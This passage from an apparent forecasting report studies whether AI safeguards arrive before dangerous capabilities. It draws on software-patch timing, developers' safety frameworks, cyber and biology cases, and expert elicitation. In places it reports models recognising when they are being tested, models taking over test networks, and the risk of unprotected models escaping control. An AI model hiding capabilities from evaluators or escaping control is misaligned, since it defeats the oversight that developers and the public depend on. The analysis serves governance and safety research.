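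CERT/CC also accepts that nobody can test the assumption of equal chances, because nobody has seen software security without any skill. It treats scores near zero as a lack of evidence, but scores above 0.9 as reliable signs of skill. The Microsoft example suggests that even a score above 0.9 may mostly reflect a lack of attacks.

### Dating the fix and the attack

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, studied only flaws with published evidence that attackers had used them. They found 3,758 such flaws, but only 590 of them, or 15.7%, also had dated evidence of a patch. They excluded another 135 because the date of exploitation came from a day when someone had added a large batch of old cases to a catalogue or database. This left 455 pairs of dates:

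| Order of the recorded dates | Flaws | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patch first | 307 | 188 days |
| Exploitation first | 59 | 7.6 days |
| Unknown | 89 | – |

The order is unknown for 89 flaws because both dates fall on the same day and at least one has no time of day. Among the rest, the patch came first in 84% of cases. Including the 89 flaws, the share would be 67% if the patch came first for none of them and 87% if it came first for all of them.

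The recorded order is weak evidence of the true order, mainly because 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw. A catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has seen an attack, sometimes years after. If attacks began in March, the vendor released a patch in April and a catalogue listed the flaw in May, the records would show the patch first. Another 875 dates are first detections by decoy computers or similar sensors, which show only when attackers reached that sensor.

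The patch dates can be late too. For most software libraries, the first dated fix comes from a distributor such as Red Hat, which may package it months after the original developers release it. Among the 59 flaws with an exploitation date before the patch date, 50 of the exploitation dates are catalogue listings and 42 of the patch dates are Red Hat fixes. The 7.6-day figure therefore mostly measures the time from a listing to a distributor's fix. Late listings shorten the measured period of exposure and late patch dates lengthen it, so the true period could be shorter or longer than 7.6 days.

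Of the 3,168 flaws without dated patch evidence, 821 have a link labelled as a patch but no release date, so a flaw without a date may still have a patch. The 455 pairs are mostly flaws in products from suppliers that publish dates, especially Red Hat and Microsoft, so they may not represent the rest.

Labelling mistakes can also change the result. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were really dates when someone had published an exploit. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Where exploitation came first, the median delay between exploitation and patch fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days. They found the mistake because they had kept the source of every date.

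### Which flaws to count

The security company Mandiant got nearly the opposite result. Of the 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that it tracked as exploited, attackers had used 97 before a patch was available, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. The table compares the three data sets with the same luck baseline of 37.5%.

| Flaws counted | Fix before attacks | Skill score |
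|---|---|---|
| All flaws Microsoft patched, 2017–2020 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Exploited flaws with two dates in a known order | 84% | 0.74 |
| Exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and tracked by Mandiant | 30% | −0.12 |

The change between the first row and the last may reflect differences in the data rather than a decline in vendors' skill. The Microsoft data include flaws that nobody attacked, and the second row relies on catalogue dates that are often late. Mandiant investigates break-ins, so it may be more likely to notice attacks that no patch could have stopped.

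An average delay also doesn't show which event usually came first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant's mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025, and concludes that attackers routinely strike before a patch is released. That may be true, but a few very early attacks could produce the same mean. For 2023, Mandiant reported a mean of five days after the patch, even though attackers had used 70% of the flaws before a patch existed.

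Other records show no such acceleration. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE entry to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. For flaws listed within 90 days, the median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the share of known exploited flaws attacked by the day of their CVE entry fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. These results don't contradict Mandiant's, because a catalogue listing can come long after the first attack, and a flaw's CVE entry and patch can have different dates. Recent data are also incomplete because, as VulnCheck warns, evidence of exploitation often appears well after a flaw becomes public. A flaw with no known attack is therefore a censored case.

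### A fix that users haven't installed

Even when a fix comes first, it protects only the people who install it. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed flaws in Maven, a system through which Java programmers share software libraries. For 593 flaws, they could date the fix, the first release containing it and the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The fixed release came before the database entry in 82% of cases. For the other 106, it came between a few days and more than four months after the entry.

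Projects that used the libraries were much slower. Of 1,677 updates to a fixed release, 85% came after the database entry, and half of those came more than 88 days after it. A project depended on a vulnerable library in 44,450 cases, but only these 1,677 had a known update date. The figures leave out projects that never updated, so the full record may be worse.

We can compare these results only roughly with the luck baseline, because the model has one installation date for each flaw, while the study has one for each project. By luck, the fix would be ready before the public entry 11% of the time, so the study's 82% gives a skill score of 0.80. The fix would be installed by then 3.7% of the time by luck, so the study's 15% gives a score of only 0.11.

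The 82% also depends on what counts as public. For 261 of the 593 flaws, developers had discussed the problem openly, usually before they fixed it. If a flaw counts as public once such a discussion begins, the fixed release came first in only 271 cases, or 46%.

Most projects were not responding to the flaw when they updated. In a sample of 171 update records, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Projects with a tool that automatically proposes new versions took a median of 10 days to install a fixed release, compared with 111 days for those without one. Better-maintained projects may be more likely to use such a tool, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

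### Applying the method to AI

AI forecasters can use the same approach with a smaller set of events. Suppose that a dangerous capability has to exist before anyone can misuse it, and that a safeguard has to be ready before anyone can put it into use. These four events have six possible histories. If each possible next step is equally likely, luck gives these frequencies:

| Order | Frequency from luck |
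|---|---|
| Safeguard ready before misuse | 75% |
| Safeguard in use before misuse | 50% |
| Safeguard in use before the capability exists | 25% |

If a developer had safeguards ready before misuse in three quarters of cases, its skill score would therefore be zero. If the safeguards were in use before the capability existed in three quarters of cases, the score would be 0.67.

However, the baseline depends on how finely we divide the events. If we split the safeguard's preparation into two steps, finding a method and building it into a product, luck alone would make the safeguard ready before misuse 50% of the time instead of 75%. A developer who achieved this order 80% of the time would then score 0.6 instead of 0.2 without doing anything differently. Researchers should therefore choose the events before they look at the results. CERT/CC suggests comparing each team with the average of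 other teams instead of with luck, but this requires many past cases.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's way of recording dates is easier to copy. For each event, they record the earliest evidence and its source, precision and type. For AI, the day OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level would be only the latest date by which the capability existed. Two such dates can't establish an order, because either event could have happened much earlier. Forecasters also need evidence that an event had not yet happened, such as a careful test that an earlier model failed. The capability would then have arrived between that test and the confirmation. Regular testing could therefore provide better dates for AI capabilities than catalogues provide for attacks.

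AI has too few repeated cases to measure order reliably. Microsoft's 97% is based on 2,694 flaws, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. If researchers had ten AI capabilities and the safeguard came first for seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 35% to 93%. A fair coin flipped ten times would land heads seven or more times 17% of the time. Even these figures assume the ten cases are independent.

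The cases would also be harder to compare. Software flaws vary, but the response is nearly always a change to the faulty program. AI safeguards range from a filter that a company can update in a day to a law that takes years to pass. Software fixes are also fairly durable. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. An AI safeguard, however, may work today and fail on the next model.

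Finally, software flaws usually enter the CVE list whether or not attackers use them. AI has no equivalent list of dangerous capabilities and their safeguards, so researchers would have to choose the cases themselves. If they started from well-known incidents, they would find mostly safeguards that came too late. Mandiant's data may have the same bias because it starts from break-ins.

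## Which came first in AI so far

The record of when dangerous AI capabilities and their safeguards arrived has only a handful of cases, and the companies that built the models supplied most of the dates. These companies also wrote the rules for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguard has to be ready by then.

### Rules that try to fix the order

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks from its models. A strict framework commits the developer not to deploy a model past a stated capability threshold, or train a stronger one, until the matching safeguard is ready. In the four-state model, this commitment is meant to prevent the move from "neither" to "capability only". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that thirteen organisations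 had published a framework by October 2025.

Anthropic's framework was strict until early 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below every capability threshold or had the protections required for passing one. In the second case, Anthropic had to have already put in place a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and checked that the model did not need more. Anthropic also had to use stronger protections if it had not yet established that a model was far enough below the threshold. The rule therefore took effect when tests could no longer rule the capability out, which may be well before the capability exists.

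The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, shows how often the company has rewritten the rule since September 2023:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin between tests and thresholds; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more duty to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
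| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | Company plans and industry recommendations replace the strict rule |
| April and July 2026 | Two revisions of the automated-research threshold |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. But a safety margin lets a company notice a threshold before a model crosses it, and Anthropic gave up its fixed margin because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to justify a precise number.

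The February 2026 rewrite went furthest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped it, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

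Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation most likely to produce an exposure gap. In such a race, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. It can still choose to pause, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

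### When a competitor moves first

Other frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit versions of this idea at six companies. Anthropic's version, in force from October 2024 until the rewrite, allowed the company to lower its requirements because it would itself add little to the risk.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has crossed the threshold without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind deleted a broader clause in September 2025, but it may still relax security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.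 Microsoft and Amazon measure a model's danger against tools that are already available.

Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the "critical" level only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model. If this is read literally, a second model with the same ability might never reach that level. A forecaster using the definition could therefore record the capability as absent at one company because another company already had it.

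Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses reliably. A company would have to establish what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, even though it struggles to answer the same questions about its own models. The total risk would also have to stay the same. For misuse, this requires that attackers already know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. For accidents and loss of control, the total risk is even less likely to stay the same, because every additional unprotected model adds its own chance of failure.

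A small example shows how much the clauses could matter. Suppose three companies each have an independent 80% chance of having a safeguard ready when their models become dangerous. All three are ready 51% of the time, and on average 0.6 of the models are unprotected. If the other two companies drop their safeguards whenever one is not ready, all three models are still protected 51% of the time, but the average number unprotected rises to about 1.5. An attacker who could always find the weakest model would be no better off. But if each unprotected model had a 1% chance of escaping control, the risk of an escape would rise from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The example exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's clause, since OpenAI would have to keep some advantage over its rival.

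### Biology

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Anthropic requires these protections for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons capable of mass harm, but it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections, but began work on them because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

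We therefore know when the safeguard arrived, but not when the capability did. The protections were in place when Opus 4 was released, so they were on time if the capability arrived with that model and early if it arrived later. Either way, the model created no exposure gap for users, provided the protections worked.

The protections consisted of deployment measures and security controls. Classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related help, while monitoring and rewards for outside testers helped Anthropic find and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, and the deployment measures did not target those that work only in isolated cases. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief copying such a large file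 would be easier to catch. "In force" here means that Anthropic had switched the protections on.

The answer also depends on which version of the standard we use. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed ASL-3 so that it no longer required security against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but under the standard as it stood on 13 May, we would need more evidence before recording the safeguard as present.

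OpenAI made a similar decision when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, on 17 July 2025. In the system card, OpenAI rated the release High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite evidence that it had reached the threshold, and it activated the matching safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. In biology, the strict rule therefore seems to have produced the intended order, at least at the companies that published their decisions.

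### Cyber operations

The record on cyber capabilities is less clear. It begins in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the High-rated model whose safeguards OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Restricting access is the fastest safeguard because it needs no new research. But it covers only one company's model, and by September OpenAI had released a model that it rated Critical, with different protections.

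Later, on 9 November, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A record of safeguards therefore has to include who can use each version.

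OpenAI's Astra has the most complete set of dates, and they support three different orders:

- OpenAI confirmed the Critical capability on 1 September and released the model with its safeguards on 3 September. The capability came first by two days, or by 27 days if we count from the August announcement that OpenAI could not rule it out.
- If exposure begins when the public gets access, the safeguards were ready on time.
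- The UK AI Security Institute published its own evidence on 1 December. A forecaster who accepted only official evaluators would date the capability 89 days after the safeguards.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute had turned the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured what the models could do, not whether OpenAI's protections would have stopped them. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating. The paper's December date mainly reflects when the institute finished and published the work, since GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for three months.

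### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case of a recorded capability without a complete safeguard, and also the hardest to put a date on. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate.

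Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold improvement overall, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to its research. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

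The company revised this definition on 8 July 2026 to make clear that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the situation as of 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold yearly improvement instead of an 81-fold one.

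METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the published findings that it had.

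Anthropic's own position moved within two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the changes:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed one in the past until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
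| 9 November | Its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A forecaster still has a choice of dates from 15 July to 10 November, and a strict reader could say that no existing model has crossed the threshold.

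The matching safeguards have no single date either. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue unusually ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It also promises outside review of its risk reports. METR published a review of one section of a risk report five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so part of this safeguard came first. But the policy sets no date for completing all the safeguards, and on 10 November Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The capability came first unless Anthropic had already completed them all.

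Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If a company can count a threshold as met when it only expects to reach it, the warning can come earlier, but the date then depends on forecasts the public can't see.

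### Duties in law

Laws have the most exact dates in the record. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

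| Threshold, with first recorded date | EU duties | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, precautionary, May 2025 | Law later | Law later | Law later |
| Cyber, High, February 2026 | Law first | Law first | Law later |
| Cyber, Critical, September 2026 | Law first | Law first | Law later |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Law first | Law first | Law later |

The EU duties took effect 72 days after the first biology case. Because Claude Opus 4 was already on the market, the transitional period gave Anthropic two more years to make that model comply. By the time of the Critical cyber rating, the duties had applied for 13 months, but the Commission had been able to enforce them for only 30 days.

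"Law first" is also a weaker claim than "safeguard first". These laws mainly require developers to assess severe risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents, and they largely let companies choose their own thresholds. Anthropic keeps its own definition of catastrophic risk and addresses California's in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. A company can meet such general duties without having a safeguard that works against a particular capability, as the Hugging Face attack showed in July.

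### Why the recorded order can differ from the true one

A company knows when it switches a filter on, but it has to rely on tests to find out when a capability arrived, and those tests can be late or miss the capability altogether. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this difference.

They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators have tests for different levels of it. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate can only be too low. If the tests have a constant sensitivity $k$ and the true level $y$ has passed a threshold $y^*$, the chance that nobody has noticed yet is

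$$P(\text{not detected}) = e^{-k(y - y^*)}$$

This is the survival formula again, with danger in place of time. In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per period. The table gives results for sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which match their reported figures, and for tests that become much weaker above level 6.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Crossing never detected | Average delay when detected |
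|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Almost never | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

Bova and colleagues describe two failures. The first is bias, in which the estimate falls further below the truth as models advance beyond the levels that evaluators can test well. The estimate is about half a level too low with a sensitivity of 2, and nearly two levels too low with a sensitivity of 0.5. The second is late detection of the threshold, which happens when evaluators have good tests below the threshold and poor ones above it.

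Testing only for the highest levels of danger does not solve both problems. Evaluators would eventually notice that the threshold had been crossed, but before then they would badly underestimate the danger, and they would have little time to prepare. The paper therefore recommends balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers.

In the last row of the table, weakening the tests above level 6 shortens the average delay from 1.5 to 1.3 periods. The average falls because it includes only the crossings that evaluators find, and they now miss many that they would otherwise have found late. Anyone who builds a record like this one could therefore mistake weaker testing for an improvement.

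Detecting capabilities late biases the recorded order towards "safeguard first". Suppose that detection takes three months on average, with a constant hazard, and that the safeguard really arrives one month after the capability. Detection will take longer than a month in $e^{-1/3}$, or 72%, of cases, and in all of these the safeguard will be recorded first. If the safeguard arrives six months after the capability, the recorded order will still be wrong 14% of the time. Recording a safeguard when a company announces it, before it works, causes an error in the same direction.

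Precaution can have the opposite effect. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a capability may record a threshold as reached when its AI system hasn't reached it, which may have happened with Claude Opus 4. The model of arrival order excludes such false alarms.

Detection appears to be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration soon enough. Bova and colleagues add two human causes. People under a deadline may explain away an early warning, and a company may report only how dangerous a model is with safeguards applied, even though those safeguards are new and unproven.

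### The record for 2025 and 2026

| Case | Threshold reported | Safeguard in force | Recorded order | Who supplied the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Claude Opus 4 | Not confirmed at release | 22 May 2025 | Safeguard first | Anthropic |
| Biology: ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025, as a precaution | 17 July 2025 | Same day | OpenAI |
| Cyber: GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | OpenAI and the Midas Project |
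| Cyber: Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026, restricted access | Same month | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Cyber: GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Capability first, by two days | OpenAI; the UK institute supported the rating in December |
| Automated research: Anthropic | 10 November 2026, by expectation | No date for the full set | Capability first, unless the set was already complete | Anthropic; METR reviewed earlier evidence |
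| General duties: EU AI Act | 22 May 2025, first precautionary case | 2 August 2025 | Capability first, if Opus 4 had it | Anthropic and the legal text |

The choice of milestone changes this record more than any new case would. Four of the five model releases had their main safeguard in place when the model reached its users, and the fifth is disputed. But none of the five is confirmed to have had its main safeguard ready before the capability existed inside the company. The first count is suited to studying misuse by customers, and the second to studying harm that a model might cause during development, as OpenAI's test agents did in July.

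Four successes out of four would be a 1-in-16 result if each order were a coin toss, so chance is a poor explanation. But the companies chose when to release these models, and two of them had rules requiring them to wait. The four cases are evidence that a developer can hold back a release until its protections are in place. They can't be used to estimate the hazard rates for a forecast, because they don't show how long the safeguards would have taken if the companies had been less patient, or what a developer with no such rule would have done. All five releases also came from two companies, so they are not five independent observations.

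The intervals between thresholds may be more useful to a forecaster than the order. OpenAI's cyber ratings went from High to Critical in about seven months. At the UK institute, models first beat a small, weakly defended network in April and had beaten the institute's hardest network by December. If a developer waits for models to reach one threshold before starting work on the safeguard for the next, it may have well under a year to finish.

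## Whether experts can supply the hazards

With so few cases on record, most of the hazards in a model of order have to come from people's judgement. In elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts, an analyst usually turns an expert's answers into a probability distribution. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that go back to the 1960s and concludes that few modellers routinely use them. One obstacle it lists is that some methods handle only one uncertain quantity at a time. This matters especially for forecasts of order, because the order of two events depends on the joint distribution of their dates.

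### Questions people can answer

A biologist asked for the hazard of a dangerous capability in 2029 has to imagine that 2029 has begun and the capability has not yet arrived, and then estimate its rate of arrival per year. Nobody could check the answer later, because people can observe when a capability arrives but not what its hazard was.

Cooney and White (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, report a consensus among researchers that it is better to ask about things people can observe. A model's parameters may interact, or go through several calculations before they affect anything visible, so an expert can't easily tell what a given value implies. In a survival study, the analyst can instead ask what share of patients will still be alive at a certain time. For AI, suitable questions might be:

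- What is the probability that a model will have passed this test by the end of 2028?
- By what date is it as likely as not that one will have passed?
- If the capability arrives in January 2028 and no safeguard exists, what is the probability that one will be in force a year later?

However, Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*, list observable quantities such as median survival time, but found in practice that experts preferred to judge hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. Medical researchers see these ratios in trial reports, so they may have an intuition for them that AI experts lack.

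### From two answers to a hazard curve

If an expert gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving within two years and a 70% chance within five, no constant hazard fits both estimates, because a hazard that gives 30% within two years gives only 59% within five.

The Weibull distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, allows the hazard to rise or fall. Its survival probability and hazard are

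$$S(t) = e^{-(t/b)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{b}\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^{k-1}$$

The shape, $k$, determines whether the hazard rises (above 1), stays constant (exactly 1) or falls (below 1). The scale, $b$, is in years and stretches the curve. Two answers are enough to find both:

1. The chance that the capability is still missing is 70% after two years and 30% after five. The total hazard is therefore $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ by year two and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ by year five.
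2. In a Weibull distribution the total hazard is $(t/b)^k$, so the ratio of these two numbers, 3.38, must equal $(5/2)^k$. This gives $k = \ln 3.38 / \ln 2.5 = 1.33$.
3. Putting this shape into $(5/b)^k = 1.204$ gives a scale of 4.35 years.

| Years from now | Hazard per year | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 95% |

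The expert supplied only the second and third probabilities. The analyst should now read out the others and ask whether they sound right, as Salsbury and colleagues do in their procedure. The expert might think 95% is much too high and say 80% instead, because a capability that hasn't arrived within five years has probably hit an obstacle. The average hazard would then be 0.18 a year for the first two years, 0.28 for the next three and 0.08 for the five after that. A Weibull hazard can't rise and then fall, so the analyst should use these three values directly or choose another curve.

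It is harder to find out how firmly an expert holds an opinion. Suppose two experts both give a median of three years and believe that the hazard is constant, but neither knows its exact value, and their uncertainty about it follows the usual gamma distribution. One has evidence worth 10 past cases and the other has evidence worth 100. Asked for two dates that divide the future into three equally likely periods, the first should answer 1.73 and 4.85 years and the second 1.75 and 4.76. These answers differ by at most about a month, and nobody can judge such dates that precisely. Cooney and White suggest asking for a single percentile and, separately, how many observations the opinion is worth.

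The firmness of an expert's estimate matters when time passes without an arrival. After two such years, an expert whose opinion was worth only one case should cut the hazard from 0.33 to 0.20 a year, while an expert with evidence worth 100 cases should leave it at about 0.23.

### The hazard after another event

A multi-state model also needs the safeguard's hazard once the capability exists. Salsbury and colleagues faced a similar problem with cancer drugs that take time to work. In one lung cancer trial, the survival curves for the old and new drugs were the same for about three months and then separated. To describe such a drug in advance, they ask a series of questions, each assuming an answer to the one before. Will the drug affect survival? If so, will the effect be delayed? How long will the delay last, and what will the hazard ratio be afterwards?

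For AI, the capability's arrival takes the place of the drug, and the event to wait for is the safeguard. An analyst might ask an expert to suppose that the capability arrives on 1 January 2028 and that no safeguard exists:

1. What is the probability that this speeds up work on the safeguard? (80%)
2. If it does, how long will it take for the work to speed up? (Six months)
3. If there is still no safeguard by then, what is the probability that one arrives within a further year? (50%)

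The last answer converts to a hazard of 0.69 a year. If the safeguard's hazard is otherwise 0.2 a year, the probability that it arrives within two years of the capability is 68% with a faster response and 33% without one. The overall probability is 61%.

The analyst should keep the two cases separate instead of using one fixed average of their hazards. If two years pass without a safeguard, the chance that the capability never prompted a faster response rises from 20% to 34%. The average hazard therefore falls from 0.59 per year at six months to 0.52 per year at two years, so the longer the exposure gap has lasted, the longer the analyst should expect it to continue.

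Salsbury and colleagues also describe the shortcut of assuming that both curves have the same shape and asking only for the hazard ratio. This is risky with people who don't use hazard ratios, because "twice as fast" could mean double the hazard or half the median time. For the capability curve above, doubling the hazard shortens the median from 3.3 years to 2.0. Halving the median to 1.65 years would require a hazard 2.5 times as high.

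The date on which experts are asked to assume a capability arrives also matters. An unexpectedly early arrival suggests that all AI research is moving quickly, and some experts will allow for this while others won't. The question should therefore specify both the date and the pace of other research.

### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The best example of an elicitation by state comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for 13 possible AI capabilities and several safeguards.

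| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The first safeguard was a requirement that the most advanced models have private weights and protections against jailbreaks. The second was a law in major economies that would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

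These answers can go almost directly into a four-state model. The annual risk is 0.85 percentage points higher in "capability only" than in "both". If the safeguards have a hazard of 0.5 a year once the capability exists, as in the earlier example, the exposure gap lasts two years on average and adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of such an epidemic.

However, the 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already allows for the chance that AI will have the capability by then and is not specific to the "neither" state. An expert who gave both 0.3% and 1.25% could consistently put the chance of an unprotected capability in 2028 at no more than 24%, because 24% of 1.25% is already 0.3%. This limit is only rough because the medians come from different people.

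Oddly, the median expert also put the risk higher if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test (1.5%) than if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%). Experts may have taken the test result as a sign of broader abilities, or the difference may be noise. Either way, the estimates are not precise enough to rank one capability above another.

The main thing missing is the order in which the capabilities and safeguards would arrive. The institute's summary gives dates for the capabilities, mostly between 2030 and 2040 (though AI had already reached one by April 2025), but none for the safeguards. According to the study, having both safeguards would remove most of the added risk. To know how much risk to expect, a government would also need the probability that a screening law and a rule on model weights both take effect in time. The two depend on different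 institutions, and the 0.4% figure applies only once both are in effect.

In a follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with access to AI and some with only the internet. The forecasters also considered a possible repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, and to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. A modeller could therefore choose the hazard of harm as soon as a new trial reported its results. The forecasters expected much smaller effects than in these scenarios, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

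### A scenario in which mitigation has no date

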